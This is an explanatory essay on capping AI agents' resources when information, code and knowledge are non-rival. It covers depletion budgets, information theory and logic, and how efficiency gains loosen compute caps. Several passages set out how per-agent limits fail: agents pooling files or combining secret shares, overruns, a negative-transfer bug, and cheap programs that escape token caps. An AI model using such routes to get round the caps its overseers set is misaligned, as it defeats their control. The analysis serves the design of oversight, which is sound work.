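# Budgets for information, code and knowledge: capping resources that use does not deplete

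## Rival goods, non-rival goods and how a resource budget works

A resource budget is a cap on how much an AI agent may consume while it works. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, running code, calling other software and handing parts of the job to other agents. The cap may cover money, computing time or the number of web searches. Each search reduces the number remaining by one, and the agent stops at zero. Using information, software or know-how does not deplete it. An agent that reads a file leaves it unchanged and can apply the contents a thousand times without using them up, so a cap on such things has to count something other than how much is left.

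### Rivalry and excludability

Economists call a good rival when one party's use of it reduces what remains for others, and non-rival when any number of parties can use it at once without reducing it. Paul Samuelson gave the modern statement of the idea in 1954, when he described a "collective consumption good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes his definition, in which each person's consumption leads to "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". Hammond points out in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson's paper was so abstract that it gave no example of either kind. A year later Samuelson gave bread as an example of a rival good, and an outdoor circus and national defence as examples of non-rival goods.

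A good is excludable if someone can stop others from using it, whether or not it is rival. In *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Desmarais-Tremblay credits the economist Richard Musgrave with first combining the two criteria in one definition, in 1969, and traces the four-way table now common in textbooks to a 1973 work by Musgrave and Musgrave.

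| | Rival | Non-rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excludable | a bag of rice, a car | a film showing in a cinema |
| Non-excludable | fish in the open sea | national defence |

Goods move between the rows of this table quite easily. Cars are excludable partly because locks are cheap and governments prosecute theft. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to radio broadcasts, but digital technology changed that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Locks, laws and encryption can therefore make a non-excludable good excludable, but they don't make a non-rival good rival. An encrypted film is still complete after a thousand viewings.

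The line between rival and non-rival goods is not always clear. Stephen Enke, an early critic whom Hammond discusses, objected that one person gets less out of highways and public libraries when other people use them too. That is true, but the scarce thing in those cases is road space or a particular copy of a book. Readers do not use up the words in the book. The same distinction between a non-rival good and the rival things that carry it applies throughout computing, where a file needs a disk and a program needs a processor.

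### Data, code and knowledge

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) define information as all non-rival economic goods, which they equate with goods that a string of ones and zeros can represent completely. (The two categories are not quite the same, since national defence is non-rival and is not a bit string, but the difference does not affect what follows.) They divide information into ideas and data. They follow the economist Paul Romer in defining an idea as a set of instructions for making an economic good. Data is all other information, such as medical records, location histories and labelled photographs.

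Their main example is the self-driving car. The sensor readings and the records of how expert drivers responded are data. Engineers fit a model to this data, and the resulting program is an idea because it consists of instructions for driving. A million cars can run it at the same time. Code therefore belongs with ideas, as do the parameters of a trained AI model, although on disk they look like any other large table of numbers.

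Knowledge is a looser term, best reserved for facts and ideas that an agent has taken in and can apply, whether or not they are written down. Jones and Tonetti observe that people need long education to pass ideas on, and that engineers then take those ideas with them when they change employers. Data can be sent almost instantly, but its owner can encrypt and monitor it, so data may be easier than ideas both to share and to restrict. This contrast is weaker for an AI agent than for an engineer, because what the agent has learned is stored in its parameters, notes or working text, which can be copied as fast as any other file.

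### First copies and later copies

Non-rival goods usually cost much more to create than to copy. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, noted that transmitting a body of information often costs very little, and that without legal protection any single buyer can break the seller's monopoly by reproducing it. If creating the good costs F and each copy costs m, then n copies cost F + mn in total, with F large and m close to zero. A program that costs $1 million to write and one cent to copy costs $1,000,000.01 for one user and $1,010,000 for a million users. A spending cap of $100 would rule out writing that program but allow 10,000 copies of it.

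Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, describes this pattern of high fixed costs and low marginal costs as rare among physical products but the baseline case for information goods. He says microchips come close, since a factory can cost several billion dollars and each additional chip only a few dollars. A low marginal cost does not make a good non-rival, however. A chip is still a rival good because two computers in different rooms cannot both contain the same one.

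Arrow also observed that the use of information need not depend on the scale of production. A factory that knows a better process applies the same knowledge to ten units or ten thousand, so counting applications does not measure how much the factory knows. He also noted that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. A supervisor who wants to inspect each item before deciding whether it belongs in an agent's budget has a milder version of this problem, because somebody or something has to read the item first.

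### A budget that works by subtraction

A depletion budget enforces a cap by subtracting each act of consumption from a fixed allowance. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give a plain formal version. For each resource i, a contract sets a limit bᵢ. A monitor outside the agent keeps a running total cᵢ(t), the amount the agent has consumed by time t, which can rise or stay level but never fall. The agent stays within its contract as long as

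cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i.

The remainder is bᵢ − cᵢ(t), and exhausting any one resource stops the agent even if the others are untouched. (There is a small wrinkle at the boundary. The stopping condition fires when cᵢ reaches bᵢ, so an agent that spends its allowance exactly has met the constraint and gets stopped anyway.)

The contract meters tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), calls to outside software, rounds of iteration, web searches, seconds of computing time and outside costs in dollars. A sample contract allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, 10 rounds and $5. A separate term limits elapsed time. None of these quantities measures what the agent finds out. A search reduces the search allowance by one whether it turns up a bus timetable or a trade secret.

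A running total that never falls suits resources that are used up, such as money. Memory is also rival, but a program gives it back after using it, so the natural cap is on how much the program holds at one time.

Budgets of this kind also pass cleanly from one agent to another. Suppose a parent agent with budget B creates sub-agents and gives them allowances b₁, b₂ and so on. The conservation rule requires that the allowances add up to no more than B. If each sub-agent j then keeps its own consumption cⱼ within bⱼ, it follows that

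Σcⱼ ≤ Σbⱼ ≤ B,

and a sub-agent can divide its share further under the same rule, to any depth. Ye and Tan suggest a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, for coordination and surprises. The parent can split the rest equally or by estimated difficulty, or let the sub-agents request amounts up to a ceiling, and whatever a finished sub-agent has not spent goes back into a common pool. All of this relies on the parent no longer having what it gave away, which is false of a file.

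Ye and Tan tested the rule on a research pipeline of three agents working in sequence: a researcher, an analyser and a reporter. The agents shared a budget of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. Across 50 trials, each on a different topic, the allowances never added up to more than the shared budget. In one trial, though, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

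Those two results concern different quantities. The parent can check the sum of the allowances before any work starts, so a correct program should pass every time. Actual consumption is harder to limit, because the token count for a language model call is available only after the call returns. Ye and Tan present the halt as evidence that enforcement works, and the agent did stop, but it overran its budget by 40 percent.

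If the monitor checks after every call and no single call can use more than m tokens, an agent can exceed its budget b by less than m, because its total was below b before its last call. With k sub-agents under the same arrangement, combined consumption stays below B + km. The budget therefore still limits total consumption, provided that the size of each call is capped.

### Why cap an agent's resources

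The everyday reason for a budget is to limit the bill. Ye and Tan open with an incident from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. In their test on 70 programming problems, agents capped at 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision used 90 percent fewer tokens than agents with no token cap and up to six rounds. The capped agents solved 52.9 percent of the problems, compared with 60.0 percent for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, though a test on 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

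A more ambitious reason to limit resources comes from AI safety. A limit might bound what an agent can do, whatever its goal. Let P(b) be the set of plans that an agent can carry out with resources b. Raising b adds plans to the set and removes none, so for any goal, the best plan in the larger set is at least as good, by the agent's own standard, as the best plan in the smaller one. This raises the worry that agents with very different goals would all have a reason to gather money and computing power, even if nobody asked them to. Those resources are rival, so whatever these agents gathered would be unavailable to others.

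The inequality does not fully support the worry about accumulation. Gathering resources has its own drawbacks and risks, and a goal that a small budget already satisfies gives no reason to gather more. The claim that *most* goals favour accumulation also depends on which goals one includes and how one weights them. The case for a cap does not depend on that claim, because a cap at b removes every plan that needs more than b, and whoever sets it does not have to know what the agent wants.

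One of Ye and Tan's experiments illustrates on a small scale how resources limit performance. They gave a model 50 logic puzzles under several contracts. With 30 seconds per puzzle and no extended reasoning, it solved 70 percent and timed out on 26 percent. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it solved 86 percent and timed out on 10 percent. If timeouts count as failures, they account for 13 of the 15 failures under the 30-second contract, so the limit there was mostly time rather than the amount of reasoning.

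A cap of this sort limits the resources a plan can use but not the harm it can do. Deleting a company's only backup, for example, takes very few tokens. The cap also leaves out information. A password or a better algorithm is not used up when the agent acts on it, and it reduces the resources that plans need, sometimes enough to bring a plan under a cap that used to exclude it. The set of feasible plans is therefore P(b, K), where b is the budget and K is what the agent knows, and this set can grow through K while b stays fixed. So an agent has much the same reason to seek information as to seek money. But it can gain information without leaving anyone else with less of it, and a depletion budget does not record that gain.

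### Measuring information

Capping K directly requires a unit. Suppose a file sits on one of eight servers, each equally likely. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, since each answer can halve the possibilities, and the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Entropy extends this to unequal probabilities. For a variable X whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p.

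The same formula with natural logarithms instead of base 2 gives the answer in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 3 bits is about 2.08 nats.

Mutual information is the average amount by which observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the agent receives a report on whether the file is on servers 1 to 4 or servers 5 to 8. A perfectly reliable report supplies 1 bit. If the report is right nine times in ten, each server in the half it names has a probability of 0.225 and each of the others 0.025. Entropy then falls from 3 bits to about 2.47, so the report supplies about 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats.

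The length of the report does not affect this figure, and a second, identical copy adds no information. Mutual information depends on what the agent knew beforehand, so the report would supply zero bits to an agent that had already found the file. It does not measure importance, so one bit about a lunch menu counts the same as one bit about a password.

A budget for information also needs to specify whether it counts acquisition, use or disclosure. Acquisition is information entering an agent, as when it reads the report. Use is the agent applying the information, here by searching the named half of the servers first. Disclosure is information leaving the agent, for instance in a message to another agent. These counts can differ widely, since an agent may acquire information once and use it a hundred times without disclosing it, or disclose it without using it. The same event can also be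 both a use and a disclosure. Arrow held that any productive use of information is bound to reveal it at least in part, and here someone who sees which server the agent opens first can make a good guess at what the report said.

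## Why subtraction fails for things that can be copied

A depletion budget relies on two properties of the resource it meters. Using the resource leaves its holder with less, and giving it away leaves the giver without it. Tokens have both properties but documents have neither, and each missing property causes a different problem.

Suppose a parent agent has 100,000 tokens left in its budget after reading a 4,000-token document. It creates ten sub-agents and gives each one 10,000 tokens and a copy of the document.

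| | Parent before | Parent after | Each sub-agent after | Total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Copies of the document | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The conservation rule holds for the tokens but not for the copies, because the parent agent sent out ten and still has one. Each sub-agent uses 4,000 of its tokens to read its copy, so the ten use 40,000 in total. But the number of tokens used per copy depends only on the document's length, not on its contents.

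### Use no longer reduces the holding

If each sub-agent then answers questions from the document, using 500 tokens per answer, it will have used up its remaining 6,000 tokens after twelve answers and will have to stop. It will still have the entire document, and could give a thirteenth answer with another 500 tokens.

Someone could attach a counter to the document, allow twelve uses and subtract one each time, but the counter would track only the remaining permission, because use doesn't deplete the document. A sub-agent that bypasses its token meter still needs someone to supply computing power, and the supplier will eventually run out or send a bill. But once the sub-agent has the whole document, it can bypass the use counter and keep using the document without anyone supplying more of it. The counter therefore works only if every use has to pass an access check.

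Refunds fail for the same reason. Under Ye and Tan's contracts, a finished sub-agent's unspent tokens return to a common pool, and the sub-agent can no longer spend them. If a sub-agent sends the document back, the parent has two copies and the sub-agent still has one. A real refund would require erasing the sub-agent's copy and any notes it made, which a ledger entry can't do.

### Transfer no longer moves the thing

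Thomas Jefferson described the second failure in an 1813 letter, which *Give Us Back Our Tragedy* (Bracha, 2018) quotes at length. He compared the spread of ideas to lighting one candle from another: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me." Computers treat files in much the same way. A computer moves a file from one disk to another by copying it and then erasing the original, so moving a file takes one more step than sharing it.

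To apply the conservation rule to documents, a budget must count either copies or distinct documents. If it counts copies, the total in the example rises from 1 to 11, and the group breaks the rule although it has learned nothing new. If it counts distinct documents, the total stays at 1 no matter how many sub-agents receive the document, so the rule does not limit how far the document spreads.

In symbols, let Kⱼ be the set of documents that agent j holds. After the handover,

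Σ|Kⱼ| = 11, while |K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ K₁₁| = 1.

The left-hand figure adds up the agents' separate holdings, and the right-hand figure counts what they hold as a group. For tokens the two are always equal, because no two agents can hold the same token, so it doesn't matter which one a depletion budget limits. Anyone setting a budget for information has to specify which figure it limits, because several agents can hold the same information and the two figures can then differ.

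### Pooling

The gap between the two figures also lets agents get around individual limits. Suppose a folder contains fifty files and each of ten agents may open at most five. If each agent opens a different five, together they open all fifty without any agent exceeding its limit. Even without coordination, ten agents that each pick five files at random will open about 33 different files on average, since the chance that all ten miss a given file is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

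If the agents then exchange what they found, each knows the contents of all fifty files. By contrast, if ten agents with 10,000 tokens each transfer them all to one agent in the group, that agent has 100,000 and the other nine have none.

A single limit of five openings for the whole group would keep the group to five files, because openings can be added up across agents. This works only if whoever sets the limit knows which agents belong to the group. An eleventh agent with its own allowance and a way to send messages could open more files and pass their contents to the other ten.

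Counting bits instead of files does not help by itself. Suppose a safe has a four-digit code, with all 10,000 possibilities equally likely. One file contains a random four-digit number, 3851. A second file contains the last four digits of the sum of that number and the code, 1145. An agent that reads only one file learns nothing about the code, because the mutual information between that file and the code is zero bits. If two agents each read a different file and share the contents, they can subtract 3851 from 1145, add 10,000 because the result is negative, and open the safe with 7294. Together they have learned all 13.3 bits of the code, but a budget that counted each agent's reading separately would have recorded zero bits for both.

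### The same distinction in logic

In ordinary logic, a premise remains available after use. Someone who knows that it is raining, and that rain makes the road wet, can conclude that the road is wet and still know that it is raining. By contrast, someone who has a dollar, and knows that a dollar buys a coffee, can get the coffee but then no longer has the dollar.

Linear logic, which the French logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, handles the second kind of reasoning. A proof must use each premise exactly once. The expression A ⊗ B means having both A and B at the same time, and A ⊢ B means that A is enough to obtain B. One cannot in general derive

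A ⊢ A ⊗ A,

which would turn one dollar into two. A premise with an exclamation mark in front of it is exempt. A proof may use !A any number of times, or not at all, and the rule

!A ⊢ !A ⊗ !A

permits copying.

In this notation, let T stand for an allowance of 10,000 tokens and D for the document. The parent starts with ten Ts and one !D. At the end, each sub-agent has T ⊗ !D and the parent still has !D. The proof applies the copying rule to !D ten times and never to T. If the parent started with only nine Ts, no proof could end with an allowance for each of the ten sub-agents, however many copies of the document they had.

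The notation does not determine which things should have the mark. Writing D without it assumes that nobody can copy the document, and someone then has to prevent copying.

Separation logic draws a similar line for computer memory. Programmers use it to prove that parts of a program running at the same time do not interfere with one another. The statement ℓ ↦ v means that some part of the program owns memory cell ℓ, which contains the value v. The symbol ∗ joins statements about separate resources, so

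(ℓ ↦ v) ∗ (ℓ ↦ w)

is a contradiction, because two parts cannot each have full ownership of the same cell. Iris, a framework for proofs in separation logic, also has persistent statements. If P is persistent, then P ⊢ P ∗ P, and every part of the program can have its own copy.

A persistent statement stays true whatever the rest of the program does, so it is safe to copy. "The agent has 60,000 tokens left" is not persistent, because the agent may spend some. "The agent has used at least 40,000 tokens" is persistent, because the running total in a depletion budget never falls. "The agent has read the document" is also persistent. Only the remaining allowance needs protection against copying, even though the record of past spending concerns the same tokens.

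Knowledge in the everyday sense can go out of date. An agent may remember a password after its owner has changed it. The agent can pass the old password on to any number of others, but it no longer opens anything. It is still true that this was the password before the change.

### Budgets that a program cannot copy

A token allowance is information, stored in a program as a number that can be copied. A parent agent with 10,000 tokens left can mistakenly tell two sub-agents that each may spend 10,000. Software therefore has to make the allowance behave like a rival good. Agent Contracts does this with checks while the program runs. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) moves some of the checking to the compiler, which translates the source code before the program runs.

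Khan's budget is a value in the programming language Rust. It contains an amount of money in units of $0.00001 and has no copy operation. Spending from a budget consumes it and returns a smaller one. Splitting a budget consumes it and returns two that add up to the original. If code uses the old budget after either operation, the program won't compile. Khan wrote nine small programs that each broke one of the rules, and the compiler rejected all nine.

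Such a value is called affine, meaning that a program may use it at most once, whereas a linear value must be used exactly once. Affine rules therefore allow a parent to split $1.00 into $0.60 and $0.40 and then lose track of the second part, after which nobody can spend that $0.40. Khan claims only "non-duplication, not value-conservation" and accepts this loss, because a forgotten budget can only make agents spend too little.

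The compiler is most useful when several agents share a balance. Two sub-agents may check the balance at the same moment, each see enough for its own call, and together spend more than is available. Khan assigns 11 of the 110 entries in a catalogue of budget problems to delegation failures of this type. In a small reproduction, an unprotected Python program overspent in all 30 runs. Three protected versions, including one that locked the balance during each check, never overspent in 30 runs each. The Rust compiler rejected the unprotected version. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter enforced the cap just as well, so the compiler's main benefit is that it prevents programmers from forgetting the lock.

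The cap itself still uses ordinary arithmetic. Before each call, the program reserves a deliberately high estimate of the cost and refuses the call if the balance is too small. This avoids the kind of overrun Ye and Tan recorded, but the default estimate is four to six times the actual cost. The method also fails for models whose providers charge for hidden reasoning beyond the output limit the program sets.

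*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that applies the same idea while the program runs. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. Because of a bug, an early version accepted negative amounts. If an agent with 100,000 tokens transferred −20,000, it ended up with 120,000 and the second agent with −20,000, so the two balances still added up to 100,000. The program must therefore check that no share is negative, as well as checking the sum. Sikaroudi corrected the bug in the next version.

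Suppose that software of this kind works perfectly. A sub-agent uses 4,000 of its 10,000 tokens to read the document and returns the other 6,000. The software guarantees that the sub-agent cannot use those 6,000 after returning them. But the sub-agent also reports what it read, and because the report is ordinary text, any part of the program can copy it, store it or send it on.

A programmer could also declare the document uncopyable. But for the agent to read the document, the program has to send its words to a language model, which then produces new text that may repeat or paraphrase them. The compiler does not restrict this new text, because the declaration applies only to the container that held the original words.

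Concordat is a library that offers a model only the tools that suit the current stage of a task. In Sikaroudi's test with an airline's customer-service agent, tools that look things up were always available, while tools that change bookings appeared only after the customer had said yes. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. The model still had the result after the library removed the tool.

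### Is information rival after all?

The claim that information is non-rival matters in law because restrictions on use seem to need special justification if one person's use takes nothing from anyone else. Bracha explains the argument by comparing information with a common pasture. Each farmer gets the whole benefit of grazing one more animal but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so together the farmers ruin it. Property rights or some other system of rules can prevent this. If grazing did no damage, this reason for rules would disappear. Bracha concludes that property rights in information can be justified, if at all, only as a way to get people to produce it.

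Stern (2024), in *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry*, objects that this overlooks most of the ways people disagree about information. His opening example is the many musicians who told Donald Trump to stop playing their songs at campaign rallies. They did not want him to use the songs, even though the rallies did not prevent them from performing the songs themselves.

Stern proposes calling a resource rival to the extent that people have incompatible wishes about what happens to it. Wanting nobody to use the resource counts as such a wish, as when one person wants to build a theme park on a piece of land and another wants the land left alone. Rivalry therefore depends on what people want as well as on the resource. A car with four seats is non-rival for three friends going to the same place, but rival if they want to go to different places.

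He argues that the usual claim about information rests on one of two assumptions. The first is the factual assumption that people seldom mind how others use information. Nobody has shown this, and privacy laws, trade secrets and censorship all suggest that people mind quite often. The second is the moral assumption that a mere wish to keep others from using something deserves no weight. This may be right, but those who rely on it rarely say so or explain its limits.

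Suppose the author of the parent agent's document wanted only the parent to read it. The ten sub-agents now have it against the author's wishes, so the document is rival between the author and each of them on Stern's definition. Yet the author's copy and the other eleven are all still complete. The conflict gives the author a good reason to want a limit, but no amount goes down as the sub-agents read, so a depletion budget still has nothing to subtract.

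Stern more or less allows for this reply. He accepts that readers who dislike his use of the word can say instead that information is non-rival but that the usual conclusions do not follow. In that form the point applies to AI agents too. Even if one more copy takes nothing from anybody, people may still have grounds to limit copies. Stern mentions nuclear weapons technology, which several countries can possess at once but which leaves others much worse off when another country acquires it.

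Some arguments against non-rivalry use its ordinary definition. Bracha, writing six years before Stern, examines three of them. One is that firms would waste effort if they all tried to turn the same invention into a product, and another is that they would waste effort racing to improve an existing invention. Bracha replies that both concern the production of new information, so they do not show that using the old information diminishes it.

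The remaining challenge is congestion. People may tire of characters they see on every T-shirt, and a crude parody may spoil the original. Bracha agrees that this would be real rivalry in use but thinks there is little evidence for it. He compares most uses of information to breathing, which affects the air that others breathe but rarely enough to need rules. The comparison seems fair for novels and songs, where new versions often add more than they spoil. It is much less convincing for passwords, because one more person knowing a password can do more damage than a million more readers could do to a novel.

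### Depletion and loss of exclusivity

Passwords are among the many kinds of information that are valuable because few people have them. Stern lists cryptographic keys, magic tricks, gossip and inside jokes, among others. He also notes that revealing a secret destroys it if we describe it as a secret, but leaves it unchanged if we describe it as information that few people had.

Copying a secret leaves its owner with all the information but without exclusive access to it. Suppose a thief copies a random 128-bit key that unlocks an encrypted file. The owner's key still has 128 bits and still unlocks the file, but the owner can no longer keep the thief out.

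Financial information can lose much of its value without being depleted. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10, and a trader learns before anyone else that a buyer will pay $12 a share. The trader buys 1,000 shares and makes $2,000. If everyone had learned the news at the same time, the price would have gone straight to $12 and the trader would have made nothing, though the news would have been just as accurate. The trader's profit comes largely at the expense of the people who sold at $10, who would have waited if they had known. So the value of information to one holder can be a poor guide to its value to everyone together.

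A company can build a depletion budget around exclusivity. It might decide that at most three agents may know a product's launch date, and count down from three as it tells them. The subtraction works, but it tracks the company's remaining permission to tell more agents. Any of the three can tell a fourth without changing the company's count, which is the pooling problem again.

A supervisor also cannot rely on falling value to limit what an agent can do. A trading tip loses its value once everybody has it, but instructions for making a poison work as well for the thousandth reader as for the first. Whether information becomes less useful as it spreads depends on what people do with it, so a supervisor cannot tell from the number of copies alone.

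Some apparent examples of rival information combine a rival good with a non-rival one. Stern points out that telephone numbers are clearly rival, because two subscribers cannot share one without trouble. But any number of people can write down the digits, and only their assignment to a particular line is scarce. An access key for a paid online service is similar. If the parent's document contains a key that allows 1,000 requests a day, all eleven agents now have the key, but they must share the 1,000 requests. A depletion budget can count the requests but cannot usefully count the key.

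### Goods that gain value when shared

Some information becomes more valuable to the people who have it as more people get it. Steven Weber, who studied open-source software, coined the term anti-rival for such goods. A new user of a free program may report faults or write improvements that help earlier users. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave the English language as another example, since each new speaker gives the others one more person to talk to.

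Agents that work together also have anti-rival goods. Suppose the document the parent sent out describes a common format for reporting results, and two agents can combine their work only if both have it. Two copies allow one pair of agents to work together, and eleven copies allow 55 pairs (11 × 10 / 2). If each copy counted against a budget of five, only ten pairs would be possible. Six agents would go without the format, and the other five would each have four partners instead of ten.

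## Capping the computing power, storage and money that information needs

Even a shared reporting format takes up disk space, and an agent needs memory and computing time to apply it. These resources are rival, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for others, so the simplest substitute for a budget on information is an ordinary depletion budget on the resources needed to store and use it.

Some economists think that the carriers are also what matters for markets. Boldrin and Levine (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, model innovation without the monopoly power that inventors are usually thought to need to recover the cost of the first copy. In their theory, copies of ideas are rival goods, and a small copying cost is different from no cost, especially just after an invention, when few copies exist. Pollock (2005), in *Boldrin and Levine*, a set of notes on the paper, objects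 to their distinction between a fixed cost and an indivisible first copy, but under either description, half the required spending does not produce half an idea.

A supervisor can leave that dispute unsettled, but needs to know how little of a rival input each use of the information takes. If each use takes at least c units, an agent with a budget of B units can use the information at most B/c times. This bound is useful if c is large and stays large.

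### What a cap on carriers limits

Running many copies of a large program at once takes a lot of memory. If each copy needs 40 gigabytes and the supervisor provides 400, at most ten can run at the same time, no matter how many people have the file.

Sending a large file is also easy to limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model) at around 1 terabyte. Sending one such model over a connection capped at 10 gigabytes a day would take 100 days. But a 16-character password takes up 16 bytes, so 625 million of them could be sent in a day under the same cap.

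The cap works poorly once an agent has the information it needs. If each attempt to open the safe with the four-digit code uses 100 tokens, an agent that does not know the code can make 1,000 attempts with 100,000 tokens, which gives it a one-in-ten chance of opening the safe. An agent that remembers the code needs only 100 tokens. A cap below 100 tokens would stop the second agent, but it would also prevent the agent from doing almost anything else.

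### Why a fixed cap loosens

Even where c is large today, it tends to fall. A formula from the economics of growth shows what this does to a cap. Write

Y = A^σ X,

where Y is the amount of work done, X is the rival input, A is the stock of ideas, and σ is a positive number that measures how strongly output responds to ideas.

X has no exponent because, by a replication argument, doubling X alone doubles Y. A company that sorts a million documents a day on one rack of computers can sort two million by buying an identical rack and running a copy of the same program on it. It does not have to write the program again. If the company also doubles its stock of ideas, A, then Y rises by a factor of 2^(1+σ), which is four when σ is 1. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it occurs here because A is non-rival.

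If X is held at a fixed cap, Y still grows with A. If A^σ rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years the capped input does as much work as g^t times as much input did at the start. After three years, efficiency gains of 3x a year are equivalent to having 27 times as much computing, and gains of 6x a year to having 216 times as much. To keep the amount of work constant, the supervisor would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 percent of its original level in the first case and to less than 0.5 percent in the second.

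According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a fleet of machines with better algorithms is comparable to a larger fleet without them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the product of efficiency and physical computing power "effective compute". A cap on computing usually limits only the physical computing power.

The formula slightly overstates what ideas can do, because it allows them to replace any amount of the rival input. Many real jobs need a minimum amount of that input. For example, a program that has to read every document needs at least enough computing to read them, and once c falls to that minimum, B/c stops rising.

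### How fast efficiency grows

Most of the evidence concerns the computing used to train AI models, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

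C = k log F + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra computing and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own training recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

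That figure is very uncertain because k depends on just twelve models. The Llama 2 family implies gains of 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues also estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, compared with 0.55 units for the leading models as a whole. On that estimate, freezing training compute would remove somewhat less than half of the growth.

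*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, gives higher figures. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, it tracks the least training compute used to reach that level over time and fits a line. The compute needed falls by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of close to 60x. The author's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

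This method is sensitive to unusual models, and one level of the index produced a rate of almost 30,000x a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two models with wastefully large training runs drove the results. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the reader withdrew the objection. Two other objections still stand. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks. Reasoning models, which compute at length before they answer, also partly replace training compute with compute at the time of use, so some of the apparent saving is only a shift from one rival input to another.

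Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and others, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and offers a best guess of 10x a year. Compounding makes the disagreement much larger:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range per year | Gain after three years | Range after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x | 216x | 1x to 125,000x |
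| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x | 1,000x | 8x to 125,000x |
| MIRI | 20x | 2x to 200x | 8,000x | 8x to 8,000,000x |

Other evidence supports lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to computing, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while the algorithmic improvements that developers shared contributed only 7.5x. But it finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where anyone under a cap would be working. The computing needed to reach a given capability differed by up to 61x depending on the developer's own technology, so the same cap could restrict one company much more than another.

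A cap might also slow efficiency gains. Part of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent as much computing to train, not counting the computing used to train the teacher. If a cap applied to everyone, nobody could train new, larger teachers, and savings of this kind would eventually run out.

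Some algorithms help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, it suggests that ten years of better algorithms may have produced only a 20x gain, compared with 32x from better hardware. A low cap on training compute might therefore remain effective for longer than average rates of algorithmic progress suggest. However, the experiments were small, and Epoch AI points out that the results for large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

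For a single agent's budget, the price of running a model matters more than the cost of training it. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis the MIRI post cites, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They estimated that better algorithms contributed a factor of about 3. An agent capped at $100 a day can therefore do more work each year.

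### Agents that build cheaper programs

An agent can also reduce c on its own, within a single job. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tested this by giving agents far more work than they could afford to do one item at a time. Each agent had 10 hours, one graphics processor and 5 million tokens. (Output tokens counted double, and input that the system had already cached counted a tenth.)

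The agents had three jobs: extract details such as a product's material from 4.77 million entries in shop listings, judge how well the product matched the shopper's search in 2.62 million pairs, and estimate whether a machine had written each of 5.62 million documents. They received all the items at once, without the correct answers.

On the search job, the budget of 5 million tokens came to about 1.9 tokens for each of the 2.62 million pairs. For comparison, the researchers had a cheap model label pairs one by one, and it labeled 9,412 before the budget ran out. This illustrates the B/c bound, since a budget of B tokens covers at most B/c items when each item uses c tokens. The agents avoided this limit by writing a program or training a small model, then running it on every pair. These programs and small models almost never called the large model, so labeling an extra pair usually used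 no tokens.

An agent uses tokens to build the program but none to run it, so its token use follows F + mn, the formula for the cost of a first copy and n later ones, with m equal to zero. A token budget therefore limits how many tokens the agent can use to build the program but not how many items the program can process. The limit of 10 hours on one processor did restrict the number of items, but it allowed millions.

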